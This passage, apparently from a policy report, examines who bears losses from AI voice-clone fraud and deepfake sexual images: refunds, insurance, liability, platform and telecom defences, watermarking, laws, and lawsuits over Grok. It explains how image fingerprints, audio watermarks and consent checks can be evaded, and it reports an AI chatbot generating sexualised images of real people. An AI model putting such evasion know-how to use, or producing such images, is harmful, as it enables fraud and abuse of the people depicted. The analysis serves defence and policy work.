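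Britain has the most generous scheme. Since October 2024, the victim's bank has had to refund most domestic payments made because of fraud, and the receiving bank has had to contribute half of each refund. The limit was initially £85,000 per claim. Banks can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The scheme covers individuals, businesses with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets, and charities with an income below £1 million. The hospital is far too big to qualify. A village primary school that lost £8,000 might qualify if it is legally a charity with a low enough income, but most state schools would not.

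In the EU, a company's best chance of a refund is the rule on payee-name checks. If a bank fails to carry out the check and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, the bank must refund the payer. Companies can lose this protection by opting out of checks on batches of payments, and the rule does not cover payments that a clerk makes despite seeing "no match". In November 2025, EU negotiators also agreed on a broader refund for fraud in which the criminal poses as the customer's bank. That refund is for consumers, so it would not cover a company deceived by someone posing as its chief executive.

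Singapore's framework, which began in December 2024, assigns losses in a fixed order. The bank pays the whole loss if it neglected a listed duty, such as sending real-time alerts. If the bank met its duties, a phone company that failed to block fraudulent text messages pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework covers phishing in which someone enters login details on a fake website and the thief then makes the payment. It does not cover payments that a deceived clerk makes herself, and it protects only individuals and sole traders, not companies.

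Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps against scams once the government brings their sectors into the scheme. Victims do not get an automatic refund, but they can seek compensation from any of these companies that broke its duties, and several companies can share the cost. The Act also protects small businesses with fewer than 100 employees, which could include a small charity if it carries on a business.

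| | Who pays | What triggers payment | Does an institution qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Sending and receiving banks, half each | A deceived customer's domestic payment | Only very small businesses and charities |
| EU, name checks | The bank that failed to make the check | A missed check that sends money astray | Yes, unless it opted out |
| EU, agreed in November 2025 | The customer's bank | A criminal poses as that bank | No, consumers only |
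| Singapore | The bank first, then the phone company | A breach of listed duties in a phishing case | No, except sole traders |
| Australia | Any regulated business at fault | A breach of anti-scam duties | Small businesses, perhaps some charities |

### Insurance for deceived staff

An institution may hold a cyber insurance policy, which covers attacks on its computers and data, and a crime policy, which covers stolen money. Even together, they may not cover a payment that a caller persuades a clerk to make.

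The cyber insurer may argue that nothing happened to the computers. Cyber policies often require a failure of network security, and *Deepfake deception* (2026), by the law firm Kennedys, expects some insurers to argue that a deepfake involves no "security failure". It adds that definitions of phishing may require a compromised email account. The hospital would find the "security failure" argument hard to answer, because the caller never accessed its network. If the caller had used the same voice to get a doctor's password from the help desk and then logged in with it, that would have been unauthorised access, and the hospital's claim would be much stronger.

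The crime insurer may argue that the hospital handed over the money voluntarily. Many crime policies exclude such losses, even if somebody tricked the staff. Insurers sell extra cover for this under names such as "social engineering fraud" or "fraudulent instruction", usually with a separate and much lower limit. That limit is often $100,000 or $250,000, even in policies that cover millions for other kinds of theft.

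Mississippi Silicon Holdings lost about $1 million after criminals sent it false payment instructions in a supplier's name. Its policy covered up to $1 million for computer fraud but only $100,000 for social engineering. The insurer paid $100,000, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2021 that it owed no more, because the company's own employees had knowingly approved the transfers.

A claim can also fail because of how the policy defines an impostor. *Court dismisses cyber coverage suit over fraudulent wire transfer* (Souter, 2026) reports that a Mississippi law firm lost its case in March 2026 because the person who deceived it was not posing as an existing client or business partner. Such a policy would not cover a loss to someone who invents a new client. The finance director can test a policy by applying it to a particular call, such as the one about the scanner, and asking the broker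 to confirm in writing which clause would cover the loss and how much the insurer would pay.

Some policies pay only if staff made a call-back check. They don't cover the loss if a clerk forgets the check, and an institution that always makes it will seldom need the cover. Such a policy is therefore useful mainly when a proper call-back fails, for example because a thief has hijacked the executive's phone. A policy that also covers an honest employee who breaks the rule would be worth a higher premium. The institution must also be truthful on the application form, since an insurer may refuse to pay if the institution said it made call-backs and did not.

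### Claims against employees and help desks

#### The employee who paid

Saunders' *Who Is Liable In A Workplace Deepfake Fraud Incident?* suggests that an employee's liability rises with their carelessness. An employee who makes a slight mistake is normally not liable, one who ignores a known approval process may be partly liable, and one who deliberately disregards training and a clear procedure can be fully liable. The law firm cites no decided cases for this scale, and courts are unlikely to apply it so neatly.

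Fraudsters posing as the managing director of Peebles Media Group emailed a credit controller, who sent them more than £190,000. The bank refunded part of it. The company dismissed her and sued her for the remaining £108,000 or so, but a Scottish court rejected the claim in 2019.

Suing the employee is also a poor way to recover money. A clerk who earns £30,000 a year would need six years' pay to replace £180,000. Staff who expect their employer to sue them also have a strong reason to wait a day before reporting a suspected fraud, in the hope that they are wrong, and that delay may cost more than any court would award. Suing makes sense if the employee took part in the fraud, and perhaps if they knowingly broke a rule for personal advantage, but an honest clerk who believed a familiar voice should not have to pay.

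#### The outsourced help desk

A contractor has more money than a clerk, but its contract usually limits how much a customer can claim. Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant, whose help-desk staff allegedly gave passwords to a stranger, is testing such a limit.

Cognizant's staff were supposed to confirm callers' identities through a Clorox system named MyID and notify certain people after every reset. Clorox alleges that a criminal got past the checks twice in one day, according to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* in Today's General Counsel. Clorox wants $380 million, including $49 million for direct repair costs, TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* reports. Most of the rest is for alleged lost sales and similar harm.

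The 2013 contract between Clorox and Cognizant capped damages and ruled out claims for indirect losses. But the cap did not apply to gross negligence (carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake) or to certain duties about data. Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* explains that these exceptions allowed the $380 million claim to continue. In March 2026 a California judge threw out a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case proceed, according to Atkins's *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (2026). Clorox still has to prove what happened, that it amounted to gross negligence, and that it caused the losses. Cognizant can argue that a better-defended network would have limited the damage from two bad resets.

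Without such an exception, a cap can leave most of a loss unrecovered even when the claim is good. If a hospital pays its help desk contractor £150,000 a year and the contract limits damages to one year's fees, the hospital recovers at most £150,000 of a £2 million loss. It should negotiate a higher limit for failures to verify callers, and write the required check into the contract so that a breach is easy to prove.

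Victims without a contract may also be able to sue. In another March 2026 ruling, a federal judge in California let students and teachers pursue negligence claims against Movate, a contractor, over a breach at the education company PowerSchool. The breach exposed information from 4,700 school districts. The judge also found one group of districts' claims adequate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026). As in the Clorox case, the judge decided only that the claims could proceed.

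### One $1 million loss from start to finish

Suppose a clerk at a company in Ohio gets a call in the cloned voice of the chief financial officer, asking for an urgent payment of $1 million. The clerk calls the officer's mobile number from the staff directory. A thief has hijacked that number and answers in the same voice, so the clerk wires the money on Tuesday afternoon to an account at another American bank.

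The real officer sees the payment on Wednesday morning. By then the thieves have sent $350,000 on to Hong Kong and turned $200,000 into cryptocurrency. The company calls its bank, signs the indemnity and files a complaint with IC3. The first receiving bank freezes the remaining $450,000 and later returns it. A bank in Hong Kong freezes $100,000, but the company gets only $60,000 of it because another victim has a claim to the rest. The company has recovered $510,000 and is still missing $490,000.

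It then spends $15,000 on a lawyer, who advises against suing either bank because the clerk had authority to send the wire and nobody at the receiving bank knew about the fraud in time. There is also no real supplier to share the loss.

The company's crime policy has a limit of $2 million, but only $250,000 for social engineering. The policy requires a call-back, which the clerk made. The insurer pays losses above the first $25,000, up to the $250,000 limit. The missing money comes to $465,000 after that deduction, so the insurer pays the full $250,000. The company loses $240,000, plus the lawyer's $15,000.

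The table compares this with two other versions. In one, the clerk made no call-back. In the other, she made the call-back, but nobody noticed the payment for a week, and by then the thieves had emptied every account.

| | Found next day, call-back made | Found next day, no call-back | Found after a week, call-back made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Returned from the American account | −$450,000 | −$450,000 | $0 |
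| Returned from Hong Kong | −$60,000 | −$60,000 | $0 |
| Refund from either bank | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Insurance | −$250,000 | $0 | −$250,000 |
| Lawyer | +$15,000 | +$15,000 | +$15,000 |
| Final cost to the company | $255,000 | $505,000 | $765,000 |

Finding the fraud the next day saved this company $510,000, about twice as much as its insurance did. Reviewing large payments to new accounts would take someone a few minutes each morning.

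The police might still seize some of the cryptocurrency a year or two later. If they return $50,000, the policy's wording will determine whether the company or the insurer has first claim to it. If the company does, its final cost in the first version falls to $205,000.

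## What platforms, phone networks and AI developers can do and must do

The phone networks that carried the calls to and from the Ohio company's clerk bore none of the loss, and neither did the developer of the voice software. Each had handled part of the attack, as the messaging app did in the hospital's case, and each could see information that the victim could not.

In the hospital's case, the app's operator could see that a new account was writing to a stranger. The phone company knew which customer or foreign network the call came from. If the attacker made the clone with an online service, its developer had a recording of the chief executive and probably an email address for the attacker. None of them could see the payment, and the activity each could see might have looked innocent.

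### Impersonating accounts

A platform can check an account's age, the device behind it and how many strangers it has messaged, then close the account or warn the recipient based on that evidence. It often can't read the messages. WhatsApp, which criminals used against Fideuram, Ferrari and WPP, encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. But when someone reports a chat, their phone sends WhatsApp the last few messages, so a clerk who reports an impostor gives the platform evidence it would otherwise lack.

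Software cannot reliably tell an impostor from a namesake or a fan, but the institution knows which accounts are real. It should verify its official accounts in advance and keep a list of each platform's reporting forms. Before reporting an impostor, staff should save the profile link and number, since both may disappear with the account.

Meta said that WhatsApp closed 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. That figure measures effort and does not show whether fewer people lost money, since an attacker who loses one account can open another.

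American law places few duties on platforms here. Section 230, a 1996 statute, protects them from most claims over what their users post. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) forbids posing as a business or its officials, but it applies to the impostor, not the platform. In September 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on extending the rule to cover platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the agency as complaining that technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". Comments closed on 30 November, according to PolicyRisk's *Lone Petitioner Urges FTC to Expose AI's Sneaky Customer Profiling*, so any new duty is some way off.

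Other governments have moved faster, mainly on advertising. In Singapore, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok will have to check advertisers against government-issued records or risk fines of up to S$1 million (Chee, 2026, *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code*). Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, proposed similar checks in July, along with swift bans for accounts behind scam advertisements (MLex, 2026, *Social media, search platforms set to face new UK duties*). These rules should help people who see advertisements for fake investments, but they would not help the hospital, because its attacker wrote to the clerk directly.

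Singapore has also issued orders that come closer to the hospital's problem. In 2025 it told Meta to act against Facebook accounts impersonating senior officials, and told Apple and Google to curb impersonation of the government on their messaging services. Victims had lost S$126.5 million to people posing as officials in the first half of that year, up from S$67.2 million a year earlier, according to Singapore Law Watch. Those losses explain why the government acted, but they came before the orders and so don't show whether the orders worked. The orders protect officials' names, so a private hospital would need its own arrangement.

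Romero-Moreno argues in *The enforced technical mandate* (2026) that the law should move from moderating content afterwards to verifying identity beforehand. That would make disposable accounts harder to get. It would also require every honest user, including a nurse who wants to report a bad hospital anonymously, to hand over identity documents.

### Removing sexual images within 48 hours

A platform has much more control over a fabricated image of a teacher posted on its service. The Take It Down Act, a US law from May 2025, covers real intimate images and "digital forgeries" made with AI. The FTC (2026) began enforcing the Act's removal rule on 19 May 2026. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours, or risk a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation.

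Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that the rule covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content. It does not cover email, so the teacher can't use it to remove a threat from her inbox. Once the image is online, she or someone she has authorised must make the removal request. Her school can find the links and fill in the form, but it can't submit the request without her authorisation.

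If the teacher reports an image at 9am on Monday, the two-day deadline lets the platform leave it up until 9am on Wednesday. By then, many pupils may already have saved it. The deadline is still useful, since without one she might wait for weeks.

Enforcement has so far consisted mostly of letters. Before the deadline, the FTC sent reminders to Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and others, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It then warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which remove the clothes from a person in a photograph, that they appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). By early December, no FTC lawsuit under the removal rule seems to have become public, and there are no good figures on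 how often platforms meet the removal deadline.

Victims can also find it hard to confirm that an image has been removed. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges that users of X prompted the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of her and that Grok posted them beneath her photograph. She reported the images in early January 2026, before the removal rule applied. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she says they "were just hidden" from her but still visible to everyone else. Her allegations are unproven, but a victim would be wise to ask someone she trusts to check from another account.

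### How image fingerprints work

A platform can find copies of an image by storing a fingerprint of it, called a hash, instead of the image itself. An ordinary file hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which are similar for pictures that look similar.

A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of eight by eight grey squares and calculates their average brightness. It writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the others, producing 64 digits. To compare two pictures, the software counts the digits that differ. Brightening the whole picture raises the average too, so few digits change. Saving it at lower quality might change two or three. Cropping one side moves the face and body into different squares and might change twenty, and flipping the picture left to right can have a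 similar effect.

The platform has to choose how many differences to allow in a match. If the digits of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, pairs of them would differ in 32 places on average, and a few pairs would match by chance.

| Differences allowed | Chance that an unrelated picture matches | Expected false matches in 100 million uploads |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 3.6 billion | 0.03 |
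| 12 | 1 in 4.4 million | 23 |
| 16 | 1 in 26,000 | About 3,900 |

Even the loosest setting in the table would miss a crop that changed twenty digits of the fingerprint. The table's false matches are for only one fingerprint, and a platform may hold millions. Real systems reduce this problem with longer fingerprints. PDQ, which Meta published for anyone to use, has 256 digits and usually counts two fingerprints as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer, though it can still miss heavily altered copies.

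AI makes the problem worse because an extortionist can generate a new picture from the same staff photograph instead of altering the old one, and the new picture's fingerprint may not resemble the first. Fingerprints of the blackmailed British school's images would not catch a new batch. The American law doesn't solve this either, since its duty covers only known identical copies. A cropped or newly generated version may need another request, which would start another 48-hour period.

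### Phone networks and the number on the screen

The phone network's best-known defence is caller-number authentication. Since 2021, American regulators have required large phone companies to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks.

When someone makes a call, their phone company attaches a digital signature with one of three ratings, based on what it knows about the caller. An "A" means that the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. A "B" means that it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right, and a "C" means that it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's phone company checks that nobody has changed the signed details, and may then show the recipient a tick or the word "verified".

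The signature covers a telephone number and a time, but not the voice. A criminal with a cloned voice and a legitimately rented number can get an "A", and so can the thief in the Ohio example, who had hijacked the finance chief's real number. A tick could even make matters worse if the clerk took it to mean that the finance chief was speaking.

The rating is also only as reliable as the company that gives it. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in a primary election. The calls displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls on the network, gave them an "A" and later paid $1 million to settle with the American telecoms regulator.

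Older parts of the network can lose the signature, and calls made inside an app such as WhatsApp never receive one. The British hospital wouldn't receive signatures at all, because Ofcom decided in 2024 not to introduce such a system for now. Ofcom relies instead on phone companies blocking calls from abroad that falsely display British numbers.

An institution can give its phone company a list of numbers that only receive calls, such as a hospital's appointments line. Networks can then block any outgoing call that displays one of those numbers. Phone companies can also check a customer's identity more carefully before moving a number to a new SIM card. This would help a good deal, because a hijacked number is one of the few things that can defeat a proper call-back.

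### Asking for consent before cloning a voice

A developer that runs voice cloning as an online service can ask for proof that the speaker agreed. In March 2025, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested how six companies handled consent, in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio. Four of the products required only that users tick a box or make a similar promise that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew (2025).

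The other two asked for more, but neither had a safeguard that would stop a determined liar. One made the user record a statement of consent, which the investigators said was easy to get around. Claburn reported for The Register that four of the six products also opened an account for anyone who gave a name and an email address. Three of those were among the four with no real consent check. No similar test seems to have been made public since, and the products may have changed.

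For a stronger check, a developer could have the speaker read a random sentence aloud and compare that voice with the recording. An attacker couldn't pass by playing an old recording, because it wouldn't contain the sentence, or by reading the sentence in his own voice, because the voices wouldn't match. A clone made with another developer's tool might still pass, so one developer's check depends partly on how careful the others are. The check would also shut out people who have lost their speech to illness and want to recreate it from old recordings, so they would need another way to prove who they are.

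Developers can also block the cloning of particular voices. The software turns an uploaded recording into numbers, as it would for cloning, and compares them with the numbers for protected people. This works better for a short list of politicians than for every chief executive. Suppose the software wrongly matches a stranger's voice to any given protected voice once in 10,000 comparisons. About 10% of innocent uploads would match somebody on a list of 1,000 voices, and nearly all would match somebody on a list of 100,000. A chief executive who wanted protection would also have to give every developer a voice sample, which could itself be stolen or misused.

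### What a watermark can survive

A watermark is a pattern that people can't notice but software can find. In the simplest method for sound, the developer keeps a secret list of +1s and −1s, one for each of the thousands of numbers in a second of digital audio, and adds a tiny multiple of this list to the speech. To test a recording, software multiplies each number in the audio by the matching entry in the list and adds up the results. In unmarked speech the pluses and minuses mostly cancel out, while in marked speech each entry contributes a small positive amount.

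Suppose the mark is 1% as strong as the speech, and the recording has 16,000 numbers per second. Ten seconds contain 160,000 numbers, so the mark adds 0.01 × 160,000 = 1,600 to the total. The speech mostly cancels out, typically leaving noise of about √160,000 = 400. The mark's contribution is four times that, and only about one unmarked recording in 30,000 would reach a total that high by chance. In one second of audio, the mark adds only 160 against noise of about 126, which is too little to detect it reliably.

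Developers tend to hide a watermark in detail that listeners don't miss, and a telephone line discards much of that detail. If the line removed half of the watermark, the ten-second total would be only twice the noise, a level that about one unmarked recording in 44 would reach by chance. Modern systems use neural networks to hide the watermark in more durable places, but when Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine audio watermarks against many kinds of distortion, none survived them all.

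Developers can also attach a signed record of how a file was made. Romero-Moreno notes that attackers often remove these records, and a live telephone call has no file to attach one to.

Even a durable watermark would not have warned the hospital's clerk, whose telephone had no software to detect it. If someone had recorded the call, the watermark could later have shown investigators which developer to ask. A missing watermark would not prove that the voice was human, because the attacker may have used a tool that never adds one.

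### Tracing accounts and watching for misuse

A developer that runs its own service can record which user made which output. After investigators compared the fake Biden recording with the output of known speech software, the developer whose software was probably used suspended an account. In July 2026 xAI sued a man, alleging that he used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Some arrests of Grok users followed reports from X, which belongs to the same group as xAI, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

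Tracing works only if somebody checks the logs and passes on what they contain. NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* describes a Wyoming woman's allegation that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her at about age 11. She says xAI sent a single tip to the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, included none of the images, and did not supply his internet address even after officials had asked repeatedly. The clearing house said in March 2026 that many companies' reports contain too little information to act on, because the law did not require more.

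Fraud is harder for a developer to spot than sexual images of children. Nearly all such images are illegal, so software can look for them in the output. A cloned voice saying "please pay the deposit today" might come from a criminal or from a company making a training video. Monitoring can still find suspicious patterns, such as a new account cloning the voices of twelve chief executives in a week.

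### Laws about the tools

The EU AI Act gives developers some duties, but gives the hospital none as a target. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. This duty, which also covers open-source systems, took effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that summer gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December. Anyone who uses a system to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, but fraudsters will ignore this rule.

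The amendments also ban AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect in December 2026, but the rules for "high-risk" systems do not apply until December 2027. Romero-Moreno calls the year between them a governance vacuum. This gap matters little to a finance office, since an ordinary voice generator is not usually a high-risk system under the Act.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people's voices, including imitations of them, as a kind of property. It allows claims against anyone who supplies a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. The legislature had musicians in mind, but the act would also cover a hospital's chief executive. If a fraudster used a clone of the executive's voice to steal from the hospital, however, the claim would belong to the executive,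 not the hospital. A developer could also argue that most of its customers clone voices with permission, so unauthorised cloning is not the product's primary purpose.

The United States came closest to a general rule on suppliers with a proposal the FTC published in March 2024. It would have made a company liable for providing goods or services if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use them for illegal impersonation. In December 2024 the agency decided not to proceed with it "at this time" (Federal Register, 2024).

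The notice lists the points the industry had disputed. Trade groups asked whether the rule would force companies to police misuse and discourage useful products. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to the "reason to know" standard. That standard was the central issue because a developer rarely knows of a particular fraud, but every developer of voice clones has reason to know that some customers will commit one. Depending on how broadly it was read, the standard could cover almost nobody or the whole industry. The agency had argued that existing law already forbids supplying the means of deception, so dropping the proposal did not make it legal, but it did leave suppliers without a clear rule.

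Legislators have gone further on sexual images. Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users make sexualised images of people without their consent, and it can fine the companies behind them $500,000 per violation. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that xAI failed to stop the law from taking effect. Masnick (2026), who also thinks people should shun such apps, calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional. The courts may still agree with him, because a court's early refusal to block a law seldom settles whether it is valid.

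### Suits against developers over what users did

The main American cases against a developer over misuse by others concern Grok, which now belongs to SpaceX.

| Who is suing | Filed | Main complaint | Latest public step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women shown in Grok images | January 2026 | xAI failed to install safeguards | Judge refused in September to pause the case or move it to Texas |
| Five people whose childhood photographs users altered | Early 2026, expanded in July | Negligence, defective design, public nuisance and other claims | Stability AI added as a defendant |
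| Amani Al-Khatahtbeh | 18 November 2026 | Grok made and posted sexualised images of her | Newly filed |
| Virginia | 23 November 2026 | Misleading claims about safeguards | Newly filed |
| Oregon | 23 November 2026 | Misleading claims, and offering Grok without adequate safeguards | Newly filed |

Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) describes the January complaint. The September ruling reported in Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* appears to be from the same case. No court has yet decided whether xAI is liable in any of the five lawsuits.

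Virginia and Oregon are suing under consumer protection law, which lets them argue about what the company promised instead of who made each image. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. Ten thousand violations would cost SpaceX up to $250 million in Oregon, but it would pay very little if the count covered only a handful of misleading statements.

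SpaceX replies that the people responsible broke its terms and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). It says it promptly tightened its protections. Virginia alleges that the company deliberately removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users (The Record, 2026, *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images*). The courts will have to decide whether users circumvented the product's safeguards or simply used the product. If users only had to type "put her in a bikini" under a stranger's photograph, it seems wrong to call that circumvention.

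A win for the states would help the hospital only indirectly. Grok's developer ran the model, could see the images and, through X, helped publish them, but the hospital does not know which developer to sue. If it found out, it would still have to show that the developer owed it a duty and that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped this criminal.

### When nobody can name or control the tool

Police usually learn which tool an attacker used by seizing a device or getting a developer's records. In the class action by children whose images were altered, the plaintiffs added Stability AI as a defendant because an app on one perpetrator's phone allegedly relied on its image generator, Stable Diffusion. A hospital defrauded from abroad will seldom have the attacker's phone to examine. The New York prosecutors named no AI product, even though they had three suspects under arrest.

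Open-weight models are a harder problem because account controls don't apply to them, and someone who runs one on their own computer can switch off its watermark. Withdrawing a commercial product doesn't stop people from using open models. Romero-Moreno points out that open video models remained available when OpenAI closed its Sora video app in March 2026.

Developers of open-weight image models have one strong option, which is to remove sexual images from the training data before release. Stability AI did that for Stable Diffusion 2 in 2022. A study by researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and elsewhere, as described by NPR, found that the filtered version produced a smaller share of sexual content than a later release. It was also much less popular than the versions before and after it. The plaintiffs' lawyer says the company then dropped the restriction to win its users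 back. Stability AI has not publicly responded to that claim.

Removing harmful material from the training data would not work well for voices, because a speech model learns to imitate people from ordinary conversation, which is not harmful. Its developer can instead publish the model with a few fixed voices and withhold the speaker encoder, the part that lets it copy a new voice. This protects the public only if no complete model is available elsewhere, and several other developers have already released one.

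### Whether making easy tools harder to misuse reduces attacks

Safeguards that determined criminals can get around may still stop less determined people. The best evidence comes from fake sexual images. Apps for "undressing" photographs had existed for years, but NPR reports that such images became far more common in 2025, when large companies' tools began to produce them. According to The Record, Grok's user base grew suddenly that December as people discovered how easy it was to make them. If ease of use increased the abuse that much, making the images harder to produce should reduce it.

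When NPR tested the bikini request in July 2026, Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused it, and the free version of Grok returned an error. Partial restrictions seem less effective. X had limited some image features to paying users, but Virginia says people could still make abusive images afterwards.

Some offenders move to another tool. The Wyoming woman's lawyer says police told her that the stepfather chose Grok because it was more responsive to his requests than other models. This suggests that the other models' safeguards had worked on him but achieved little while one popular product was more permissive.

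Suppose careful developers could close off the tools behind 60% of attacks, and two-thirds of those attackers switched to something else. Attacks would fall by 20% (0.6 × ⅓). Nobody knows what share would actually switch. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made ordinary crimes harder to commit, and found signs of displacement in only about a quarter of the observations. Most of those measures concerned physical places, though, and switching may be easier for attackers who can download another AI tool.

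The effect is probably smallest for the frauds that cost institutions most. People willing to run a scheme as elaborate as the one alleged in New York are unlikely to give up because a website asks them to record a consent statement. That requirement is more likely to deter someone who wants to frighten a single teacher, who has much less patience and may not know about open-weight models.

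## Deciding who should carry the defensive burden

Consent checks, call-backs, account bans and police work all cost money, and everyone involved in the hospital fraud could argue that someone else should pay for them. The defensive burden is the work and cost of preventing attacks, which is separate from paying for the losses they cause. Making a party pay for losses is one way to get it to prevent them, but one party can be responsible for prevention while another pays for losses. For example, a law could require a school to ring its suppliers back and still require a bank to refund the school if a fraud succeeds.

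### Who argues for what

The argument for making targets carry the burden is that they control payments and access. A caller with a convincing fake voice still needs the hospital to send the money. Some regulators also think that institutions have a duty to keep up with new threats because they have superior resources and can see warnings from across their industry, according to Sheppard Mullin lawyers in National Law Review. That reasoning fits a large bank much better than a school. EU lawmakers have made a similar argument about payment firms, which they consider technically better able to detect fraud, according to TechRepublic's *EU Reaches Landmark Deal to Curb Online Payment Fraud*. The argument therefore supports placing some of the burden on the hospital's bank as well as the hospital.

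Others would put the burden on platforms, because the deception passes through them. René Repasi, who led the European Parliament's work on new payment rules, welcomed "a liability provision for online platforms where fraud started" (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*). Under the deal, a platform that leaves fraudulent content up after a warning may have to reimburse the bank that refunded the victim. EU governments adopted the rules by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A parliamentary committee approved them on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The liability provision would do little for the hospital, because nobody had warned the messaging app about the attacker's account.

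The argument for placing the burden on developers is that they create the capability and earn money from it. Lui and Miglionico, in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, quote the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila, who thinks makers of key AI components may be best placed to foresee some risks and guard against them. She would therefore hold them liable, alone or jointly, when an AI system causes harm.

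Singapore comes closest to giving the job to the state. Its Online Criminal Harms Act lets officials order companies to stop a communication, disable content, restrict an account, block access to a site or remove an app. For scams, officials need only suspect an offence. Lui and Miglionico suggest that Singapore may have taken this approach because platforms were slow, since a regulator there found that they took at least five days on average to respond to victims. A more general reason to involve the state is that fraud and extortion are crimes, and an institution such as a hospital cannot arrest anyone or compel a foreign bank to open its records.

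Lui and Miglionico would share liability among the criminal, the developer and the platform. Romero-Moreno divides the duties by stage, with controls on a deepfake's source and distribution, and criminal and corporate liability afterwards.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Each of these arguments rests on something one party can do, but none compares the costs of doing it. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, made that comparison central in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), where he treated it as axiomatic that accident law should mainly reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, notes that Calabresi also counted the cost of running the legal system. A rule that held every payment for a month would prevent a great deal of fraud, but it would fail this test because the delays would cost more than the fraud they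 prevented.

Calabresi advised finding the "cheapest cost avoider", also called the least-cost avoider, and making that party legally responsible. The result can feel unfair. The Federalist Society's *best cost avoider* gives the example of a factory that pollutes a neighbouring household. If moving the household costs less than any other solution, the household is the best cost avoider, even though it was harming nobody.

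Like that household, a defrauded hospital may have done nothing to invite the fraud and still be the party that can prevent it most cheaply. But the party that does the work need not pay for it. The factory could pay for the household's move, and a bank could pay for a small charity's payment checks.

Posner, himself a founder of the economic study of law, criticises Calabresi for condemning negligence law without investigating how it worked in practice, and for offering no substitute. Anyone who names the cheapest avoider of AI-enabled fraud today risks the same criticism, because nobody has published a comparison of what it costs to prevent one fraud through developers' safeguards and through call-backs. In *The economics of cybersecurity*, Moore (2010) recommended that governments make organisations disclose fraud losses and security incidents, which would supply about half of the missing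 data. Developers would have to supply the rest by reporting what their safeguards cost and how many accounts they stopped.

### When the losses fall on someone else

A party that could prevent a harm cheaply may still not bother if the harm falls on others. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), illustrate this with bank cards. American banks generally had to refund a disputed transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. The British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to carelessness among bank staff, who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. Their explanation is convincing, though a comparison of two countries can't rule out other causes.

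The hospital bears the £180,000 loss itself, but patients bear the loss when their records are exposed. Hospitals therefore have a stronger reason to make call-backs than to protect records, and if left to themselves they will tend to spend too little on securing password resets. The developer of the speech model bears neither loss, so developers left to themselves will tend to spend too little on almost everything that protects strangers.

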